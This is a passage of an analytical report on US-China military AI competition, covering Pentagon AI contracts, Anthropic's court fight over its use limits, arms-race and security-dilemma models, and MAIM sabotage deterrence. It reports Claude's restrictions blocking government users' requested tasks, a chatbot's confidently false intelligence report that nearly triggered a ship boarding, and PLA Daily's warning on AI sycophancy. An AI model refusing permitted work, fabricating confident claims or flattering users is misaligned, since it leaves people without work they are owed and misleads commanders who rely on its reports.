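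The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2025) announced much larger awards on 14 July 2025, worth up to $200 million each, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, for the news site The Intercept, that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

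The four contract ceilings total $800 million, more than the $535.5 million in priced awards that CSET found for all the PLA's public AI work in 2023 and 2024. These totals don't show which military spends more, because a ceiling is only the most the Pentagon may pay (it committed about $2 million to OpenAI at signing) and CSET's figure leaves out secret purchases. But American developers hold far larger known contracts than any Chinese model developer.

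The Pentagon has since added to these deals. In September 2025 its logistics agency signed a $48 million cloud contract with Google, according to The American Conservative. DW reported that in May 2026 seven companies agreed to put their AI on classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, SpaceX (which had bought xAI) and the start-up Reflection. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle and says the agreements cover "lawful operational use". One of the companies said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on 31 August on the portal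 that Pentagon staff use for AI.

### The four kinds of tie in America

A military can use a company's model without the company's help, so use alone doesn't show that the company works with the military. In January 2025, for example, Pentagon employees used a chatbot from the Chinese firm DeepSeek for several days before the department blocked it.

The 2025 contracts are sales that also involve a good deal of joint work. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that the terms had engineers working "in lockstep" with the department. A passage reproduced by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, shows that the companies also agreed to forecast the risks of future models so that the Pentagon would avoid "strategic surprise". The institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, doubted that they could do this reliably.

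It is less clear how far the Pentagon shaped the models. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one contract document called for a version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was a draft and that it had rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The document therefore shows that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused, but it doesn't establish whether OpenAI agreed to provide one.

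Military support for the companies is harder to separate from ordinary business. The Pentagon pays for prototypes that could also improve commercial products, and in October 2025 the Air Force offered to lease land on five bases for AI data centres, though a lease at a market price is weak evidence of support. Still, if China applied the 1260H list's broad test of affiliation to American firms, all four developers would probably have qualified for listing in 2025.

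### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later made a version for them that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but its terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret clearance with those limits in force, after 18 months of checks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

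In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Officials said the company had presented 25 pages of restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans.

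The Pentagon had a practical objection. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, told Pirate Wires that a space-based missile shield might have 90 seconds to hit its target, too little time for a person to aim. He said Anthropic was open to an exception for this. But Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Amodei's answer to a question about a hypothetical missile attack had outraged Michael in December. Michael later told the court that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to exceed the limits.

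On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Claude was used in that operation and later in the war with Iran, according to Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* (2026). An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role, and Michael took the question as a sign that the company might cut off its software during a mission. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

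On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract allow "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defence. In an essay for The New York Times, Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, called the second threat "unusual but consistent with the law", since Anthropic's Claude was then the only AI model approved for the Pentagon's classified networks.

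Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company, including work unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, but the following morning Michael emailed Amodei to say "we are very close here" on contract language. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), some officials privately credited Anthropic for much of a six-to-12-month American lead over China in using AI for defence, though nobody has published a measurement supporting that figure.

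In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the Pentagon's ban became harder to maintain. A New York Times report, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), gives the fullest account of what followed. In mid-July the Air Force wrote to many of the largest military contractors, telling them to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September or risk losing all their Pentagon business. About a month later it told them to "stand by" and said they did not have to remove anything for now. A Pentagon official called the second letter temporary and said the order to remove Anthropic across the department still stood.

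By then, officials said, close to 100 percent of the military systems that had run Claude used other models. But the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic spying and code-breaking agency, was allowed to keep using Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The NSA was using it to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. One recently departed official said that stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament".

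Officials probably do not seriously fear sabotage, since they are trusting Anthropic's newest model to search for ways into China's networks, which is among the most sensitive work the government does. The Pentagon could argue that an experiment is still safer than relying on Claude during an airstrike.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August, a month before the appeals court in Washington ruled. The table summarises both decisions, relying on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) for the Washington ruling.

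| | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law from 2010 | A broader law from 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair hearing | Anthropic had a right to respond beforehand | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
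| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | Anthropic lost, 2 to 1 |

The different definitions explain part of the disagreement, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Both courts also considered whether Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. The government effectively abandoned the claim that it could in Lin's court. Anthropic can't see the military's requests to Claude or change a model once it is installed. The appeals court was more concerned about later versions, because the Pentagon has to keep updating its AI and Anthropic decides how to train each new model.

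*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, according to the appeals ruling, Claude's built-in restrictions had also stopped it more than once from doing tasks government users requested. Lin discussed one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Nothing in the record before her suggested malice.

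The courts disagree more sharply about free speech, since they were judging the same events. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term explains why the Pentagon would end the contract, but it explains much less well why Hegseth told contractors to stop unrelated business with the company. Lin found that he had no authority to give that order.

The appeals ruling also contrasts oddly with the Hesai case, in which the same court had said five weeks earlier that the Pentagon should have let the Chinese company respond before listing it. In Anthropic's case, the judges accepted that the Pentagon needed to act quickly, although Lin had found no evidence of urgency.

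On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, and in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the court to agree. The exclusion under the 2018 law stands for now.

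The status of Anthropic's original contracts is also unclear. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the Pentagon cancelled them, but government lawyers argued in California that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts.

### Records, owners and legal powers

In one respect, the PLA has been more open than the Pentagon. It published thousands of notices describing the AI it wanted, while The Intercept had to sue to get its 400 pages of American contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York, says the American military's use of AI has faced "minimal transparency". But The Intercept could sue under American law. China's freedom-of-information rules cover civilian agencies but not the army, so researchers had no comparable remedy when the PLA's notices went offline.

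State ownership is more common in China, but the American government has also begun buying shares in companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which mines rare earths. A month later the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, though neither company develops AI models.

Washington can also compel companies to help its intelligence agencies, sometimes in secret. In 2008 a secret surveillance court ordered Yahoo to hand over foreign users' communications, and the government sought fines of $250,000 a day if it refused. Yahoo challenged the demand and lost, and the public learned the details only in 2014. China's National Intelligence Law offers no clear way to contest a demand, so the right to go to court is an important difference, though Yahoo still had to comply.

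### Can a company say no?

American politicians often argue that American companies can refuse to work for their country's military and Chinese companies can't. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven supports the first half of the claim, since the government did not punish Google. Anthropic's case is more complicated, because it wanted to keep selling to the military on its own terms. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business but can't control lawful military uses of its product.

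That is a fair argument for changing suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do so. But Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have left Anthropic no way to decline. His order to contractors would have cost it several billion dollars in 2026, by the company's estimate. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that the company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the government's terms and being called a security threat.

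Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google supported it by publishing an open letter, according to Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* (2026), and filing a brief in the Washington case. Both companies still joined the classified-network deals two months later. In 2024, Google had dismissed about 50 workers after protests over a contract with the Israeli government. Chinese technology workers have also protested, most famously in a 2019 online campaign against long hours, but no comparable campaign against work for the PLA is publicly known.

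Some Chinese companies appear reluctant to see their products put to military use. In April 2022 the drone maker DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine, saying it did not want anyone to use its products for combat. In October 2022 Unitree, a robot maker that the Pentagon listed in 2026, joined Boston Dynamics and other companies in pledging not to arm general-purpose robots. But neither company was refusing an order from the PLA. In 2024 Chinese troops displayed robot dogs carrying rifles, which American lawmakers later identified as Unitree's. Unitree may have broken its pledge, or the army may have bought the robots from another seller and armed them itself.

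Chinese companies have also resisted civilian officials. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give customers' loan data to a state-backed credit agency. A year later, regulators stopped Alibaba's affiliate Ant from holding what would have been the world's largest stock-market listing, days after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in public. The regulators had financial reasons for stepping in, but other founders could easily conclude that open defiance was dangerous.

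A Chinese company can avoid military work by not bidding for public contracts, which is much safer than refusing a direct request. Because this leaves no record of a refusal, the lack of known cases doesn't prove that Chinese companies always comply. But a Chinese developer that published its limits on military use and then fought the defence ministry over them would be taking an extraordinary risk. It also couldn't take the dispute to court, because Chinese law bars courts from hearing administrative cases over acts of state in national defence.

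So the claim is too simple for both countries. Companies in both can avoid some military work, and both governments can punish them for refusing. The clearest difference is in how a company can respond. Anthropic criticised the government publicly, obtained the Pentagon's internal memo and persuaded one judge that the punishment was illegal, while continuing to operate.

### How China describes American military AI

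Chinese officials often present American military technology as a reason to develop their own. China's 2019 defence white paper accused the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority" through new technology. It also warned that the technological gap between the PLA and the strongest foreign armies was widening, and said China must modernise its military faster. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, Beijing urged countries, especially major ones, not to use the technology to seek "absolute military advantage".

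Victor Gao, vice-president of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, accused Washington in 2026 of "weaponising and militarising AI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). He said China would never let any country dominate the technology, presented Chinese open-source models as an answer to American dominance, and suggested that China's control of rare earths could limit American military uses of AI. Gao often defends Beijing's position abroad, but he was not speaking for the government.

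The record of American contracts and operations supports much of this description. The description is a weaker defence of China's own programme, because the PLA wants AI for many of the same purposes and has sought the open-weight models that Gao praised. Hegseth likewise points to the rival country, demanding unrestricted access to American models so that the United States can adopt military AI faster than China, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

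## Is this an arms race?

The United States and China compete over military AI, but their competition isn't an arms race by the usual scholarly definition, because AI accounts for only a small share of either country's known military spending. "Security dilemma" is a better description, though no more reassuring, because two governments that would both rather hold back can still end up racing if each misjudges the other.

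### The scholarly definition

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth" in the military spending of two or more countries. The rivalry, rather than domestic politics, must cause the growth. The countries must also have roughly comparable strength and closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace considered annual growth of 4 to 5 percent, after inflation, normal. In an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 to 25. The naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War is a standard example.

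Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied this definition to military AI and found that it fails on spending. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. Five years later, the four criteria look like this:

| Wallace's criterion | The United States and China |
|---|---|
| Comparable strength | Roughly met |
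| Closely linked defence policies | Met; each army plans against the other |
| Abnormal growth in military spending on both sides | Not met through AI, which takes about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget |
| Growth caused by the rivalry | Partly met; commercial investment and lobbying also play a part |

Scharre relied on an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In October 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the share was roughly 1 percent. He still rejected the term "arms race" and described an "adoption competition" instead, won by the army that best works out how to use the technology.

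The Pentagon's AI budget request has grown quickly, but Wallace's test concerns the whole military budget, of which AI is a small share. The request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer. That is about 31 percent a year, or roughly 25 percent after inflation, which is at the top of Wallace's range. (This count is evidently narrower than the $5 billion estimate.) The known value of the PLA's public AI contracts also grew by 12.5 percent between 2023 and 2024. Spending on almost any new technology grows quickly at first because it starts from a small base. Even if the Pentagon tripled its spending on AI, its total budget would rise by only about 2 percent.

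Spending is also a poorer measure of AI than of battleships. A PLA unit can download an open-weight model for almost nothing, even though its developer spent millions on it. Military budgets therefore understate what armies gain from AI. Adding private investment would produce a much larger figure, but most of that money doesn't go into weapons.

We would learn little about the risk of war by settling whether the rivalry is an arms race because, as *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out, arms races don't reliably cause wars. Much depends on how hostile the rivals are, whether attack is easier than defence, and whether each side is responding to the other or both are modernising independently at the same time. The US-China rivalry involves both reaction and independent modernisation. The PLA wants decision software partly to make up for weaknesses among its officers, which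 would exist whatever the Americans built. But both governments also cite each other's progress as a reason to move faster.

### Other objections to the term

Many people use the term anyway. In February 2025, the technology chief of Palantir, a software company with large Pentagon contracts, told Wall Street analysts, "We are in an AI arms race" (Povolny 2025, *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*). Scholars such as Williams (2025, *Winning the Defining Contest*) also treat the race as real.

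Scharre's first objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the combustion engine, not a weapon. He expects its largest long-term benefits to come from civilian productivity. Michael Horowitz, another specialist in military technology, started from the same premise in CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) but expected many AI arms races, as countries and armed groups developed different algorithms. Horowitz's version is harder to dismiss because steel and steam engines were general-purpose technologies too, and navies still raced to put them into warships. "AI" may be too broad a category, and a race in hacking tools or drone software could exist within it.

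The word "race" also implies a finishing line, such as the Moon in the space race. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, argues that AI has no finishing line and that rivals have usually copied each other's weapons quickly. This objection fails if the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could use it to dominate everyone else. Some writers fear that such a system could find an enemy's nuclear submarines or build a missile defence that stops every missile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because the enemy could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

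Chinese official policy gives little sign of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). China's "AI Plus" policy doesn't mention AGI, Transformer notes, and the five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for it. Beijing also hasn't pooled the country's computing power in one programme, as a serious state effort would require. Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council, told a panel at the US Capitol in April 2026 that the race was "an inaccurate narrative", according to the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an American advocacy group. Xue had diplomatic reasons to say so, but Rendall and colleagues also write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

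The "yet" matters because several Chinese companies aim for AGI and Beijing could decide to back them. The objection also doesn't settle whether the two countries are in a military race. Armies can compete over targeting software without superintelligence, and in that field the two countries want much the same things.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps that one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the idea in a well-known 1978 article. Charles Glaser later pointed out that frightening a rival isn't always a mistake, since it may deter an attack. But if the rival responds, both may spend more for the same balance of power, or end up with a worse kind of war. Before gas was used on the battlefields of the First World War, German interest in chemical weapons grew partly out of fear of French research. Gas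 went on to harm soldiers on both sides without gaining either army much.

AI makes the dilemma worse because its military uses are hard to see. A government can count its rival's ships by satellite, but as Scharre told Rodriguez, an army has no good way, short of fighting, to tell whether its software for controlling drone swarms is better than the enemy's. Governments therefore have to guess at their rivals' capabilities, and their guesses about the rivals' companies become part of their military planning.

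### A worked example

A simple game shows how much can depend on such a guess. Two states each decide whether to hold back on military AI or race. The payoffs are invented for illustration, and higher numbers are better for the state making the choice:

| This state's choice | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best if both hold back. But a state that holds back alone gets nothing, so its choice depends on *p*, the chance that the other races:

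holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*)

racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*

Holding back is better only if *p* is below one third. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, because each state does best by matching what it expects the other to do.

The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, which is more than the 4 each state gets when both show restraint. Racing is then worth 5 − 3*p*, which is higher than 4(1 − *p*) whatever *p* is. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although each could have had 4.

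Evidence about companies matters in the first version. Suppose that Washington thinks there is a 25 percent chance that Beijing is racing. Holding back is worth 3 and racing 2.75, so Washington holds back. It then learns that officers from a PLA cyber unit have been visiting an AI developer, as a congressional investigation reported of Zhipu. If such visits are twice as likely when Beijing is racing as when it isn't, Washington should raise its estimate to 40 percent:

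(0.25 × 2) ÷ (0.25 × 2 + 0.75) = 0.4

Racing is now worth 2.6 and holding back 2.4, so Washington races. But the officers may have come to warn the company about foreign spies. If they would have made such visits whether or not Beijing was racing, Washington's estimate of the chance that Beijing is racing should stay at 25 percent. A modest difference is enough to change the decision. If the visits are more than one and a half times as likely when Beijing is racing as when it is not, the estimate rises past one third and racing becomes the better choice.

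Counting evidence twice can have the same effect. Suppose a PLA request for DeepSeek is only 1.3 times as likely if Beijing is racing as if it isn't. The request raises the estimated probability of a race from 25 to 30 percent, which isn't enough to change the decision. If an analyst finds the same request in a second study and counts it again, the estimate reaches 36 percent.

Beijing has to make the same judgement with more public evidence, including Pentagon contracts with four leading developers and the use of Claude in two military operations. Each state then treats the other's response as evidence. For example, Washington may tighten chip controls because it fears the PLA, and Beijing may read the controls as proof that the race has started.

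In the second version, racing is always the better choice, so none of this evidence matters. Much of the argument over AI policy is about which version is closer to the truth. People who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world put the reward for racing alone at 5 or higher, while those who fear that nobody could control such a system put it well below 3.

If the first version is right, a state can help itself by reassuring its rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers ways the United States could do this, including writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern AI models and controlling which officials and staff may use the strongest systems. Such measures lower the rival's *p* only if the rival can check them, which depends on what the two governments have agreed and what means of verification they have.

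### Racing to the precipice

The game leaves out the possibility that racing itself causes a disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built that danger into a model of several teams competing to create the first very powerful AI. The teams could be companies or countries. The model works as follows:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
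- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

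A team that cuts its precautions is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. The model finds the point at which no team would gain by changing its safety level alone. The danger at that point depends on what the teams know about each other. The chances of disaster below come from the model's formulas:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*μ*) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
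|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger, because losing to a rival seems less terrible. A higher *μ* also reduces it, by making skill matter more than taking risks. More teams usually increase it.

More surprisingly, the teams are safest when none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team has more reason to cut corners on safety if it knows that it is behind or that its lead is small. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the model is right, regular news that Chinese AI systems are only months behind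 could make American developers less careful.

Governments still have reasons not to keep everything secret. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. The model also deals only with knowledge of capabilities, but in the earlier game, knowing that the other side intends to hold back makes restraint easier.

The percentages depend on strong assumptions. The model treats the first powerful AI as transformative and leaves out what happens to the runners-up, as well as regulators, spies and treaties. It assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other and that precautions always slow a team down. The assumption about precautions is questionable, since customers and armies both want reliable products, and some safety work makes AI more useful. The model is therefore better for showing which changes raise or lower the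 danger than for estimating how large it is.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, adapted the model to two states that can either race to superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. In their version, the harm from a catastrophe can also exceed the whole benefit of winning safely. Both states race if their leaders don't fear a catastrophe much and the two states are nearly level, and both pause if their leaders fear it a great deal. In between, the states may face a problem of trust like the one in the first game, or the state that is ahead may pause while the weaker one races to catch up. A smaller prize for winning makes a joint pause easier. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe. The model can show that a pause might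 serve a state's interests, but it can't show how much real leaders fear a catastrophe.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion. In a nuclear standoff, a state survives by waiting, so the more destructive a war would be, the less sense it makes to strike first. In the paper's model of the AI race, waiting makes a state no safer, because its rival's AI could still cause the disaster, so fear of disaster gives it no reason to stop. The two models differ on whether a state's restraint reduces the danger. Restraint reduces it if the other side also stops, or if the leader is far enough ahead to take its time.

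### Could the threat of sabotage prevent a race?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It argues that if one state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a military contractor, when the paper was published.

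*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that no state could rely on a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully, so each would treat the other's project as a threat to its survival. Each would also have the means to act against the other's project, because the biggest data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most labs have weak security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. Knowing this, a state might not start such a project at all.

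The proposal is meant to make these threats more predictable. States would tell each other which activities would provoke sabotage, begin with mild measures, and eventually accept inspections. The main red line would be AI that carries out AI research entirely without people, since that could produce superintelligence quickly. Under MAIM, states would stop a project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

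In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) questioned whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argued that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so a determined government might as well try. This overlooks the fact that a state that stops voluntarily keeps its data centres and can use them for something else. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protection and might avoid the riskiest methods. That is a reasonable case that the threat could slow a race, but not that it could prevent one.

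Other critics doubt that states could monitor each other's AI progress well enough. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list unclear red lines and limited visibility among their objections, and doubt that superintelligence would necessarily bring world domination. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that reliable observation is harder than the plan assumes. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *Refining MAIM*, thinks the final leap could take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years.

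The proposed red line may be hard to spot even if progress is slow. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering. People may therefore withdraw from the work gradually, with no obvious moment when they have left it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the threat works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it. They also expect any such arrangement to be temporary, because better chips and methods will keep changing what a project needs.

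Uncertainty about military ties would also complicate sabotage. Before sabotaging a project, a state would have to decide whether it was a government's bid for power or a company's commercial product. Even people who have closely studied DeepSeek's relationship with the PLA disagree about it. A state that guessed wrong could attack an ordinary business, possibly in a third country such as Malaysia, where Chinese developers have been able to rent American chips.

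Some researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, would rather make states less afraid of losing. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) borrows from measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry and focuses on making the AI industry harder to disrupt. In the first game, resilience could help by raising the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1. Holding back would then be worth 4 − 3*p*, where *p* is the chance that the other state races, and would remain the better choice until *p* reaches one half.

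### Who gains from talk of a race?

*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) argues that the race is not simply a fact that commentators describe. It compares how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek. American officials saw the Nvidia chips used to train R1 as evidence that export controls had leaked and needed tightening, while Chinese state media saw them as evidence that the controls had failed and China should rely on itself. Ordinary users were less interested in national victory. Many Americans on Reddit discussed Nvidia's share price, and engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

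Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, and officials then cite the spending and restrictions as proof of the race. The cycle is plausible, but a comparison of what people wrote about one company can't show how much of the spending would have happened anyway. Even if the rivalry is exaggerated, the PLA's requests for AI and the Pentagon's classified contracts are evidence that it exists.

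Many people who promote the idea have something to gain from it. Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", weeks before he co-wrote a paper warning against bids for AI dominance. His company, Scale AI, had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, Transformer reports. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay on beating China and soon after started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres.

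A financial interest doesn't make a claim false, and some of these people may well believe what they say. Critics have backers too, and Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported research groups that influenced the Biden administration's approach to China. Still, calling the rivalry a "race" does very little to settle which policy is right, because Anthropic cites competition with China as a reason to restrict chip sales and Nvidia cites it as a reason to allow them. Chinese companies can use the same argument, since a government that fears dependence on foreign technology will buy more from Huawei.

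Talk of an arms race can also help to create one. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, warns that an us-against-them story wins support in Washington but gives China a reason to join the race. At a Shanghai conference in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening of America's AI Action Plan, which describes a race for global dominance, had made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. Scharre advises officials to avoid the phrase "arms race" because it may encourage rivals to shorten their testing.

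American talk about AGI seems to have had very little effect on Chinese policy so far. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, but Beijing's later plans gave AGI little or no attention. US export controls on chips have had a clearer effect, making Beijing's search for domestic suppliers more urgent.

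## Could military AI cause accidents or escalation?

Military AI could cause accidents or make a crisis worse. One error reportedly came close to doing so in spring 2026, when American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship after a chatbot misidentified its cargo. People caught that mistake, but they would be less likely to catch one if software set the pace of a crisis or if an army had deployed a system without testing it properly. In experiments, language models playing national leaders often make nuclear threats, though this is weak evidence of what officers with AI advisers would do.

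### When AI misleads commanders

During the war with Iran, the US military circulated a false AI-generated intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and Feng (2026) summarises CNN's account for the Party-owned Global Times in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's cargo list, then used AI to write up the findings. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review exposed the mistake. CNN's sources called the intelligence "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

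CNN relied on four sources, and in October Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) still described the story as not independently verified. Nobody can know whether a boarding would have led to war. But this kind of failure is familiar, because chatbots often produce false statements that sound confident. Using AI again to write the report probably made the error harder to see, because readers of a polished report can't easily tell an intercepted fact from a chatbot's guess.

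In June 2026 the PLA's own newspaper, PLA Daily, warned about a different failure, AI "sycophancy", which is the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). The newspaper blamed training methods that rely on human feedback, since people tend to reward answers they agree with. It said a sycophantic model could distort assessments, ignore alternatives and make "strategic miscalculations" more likely. It did not report a case of this happening to the PLA.

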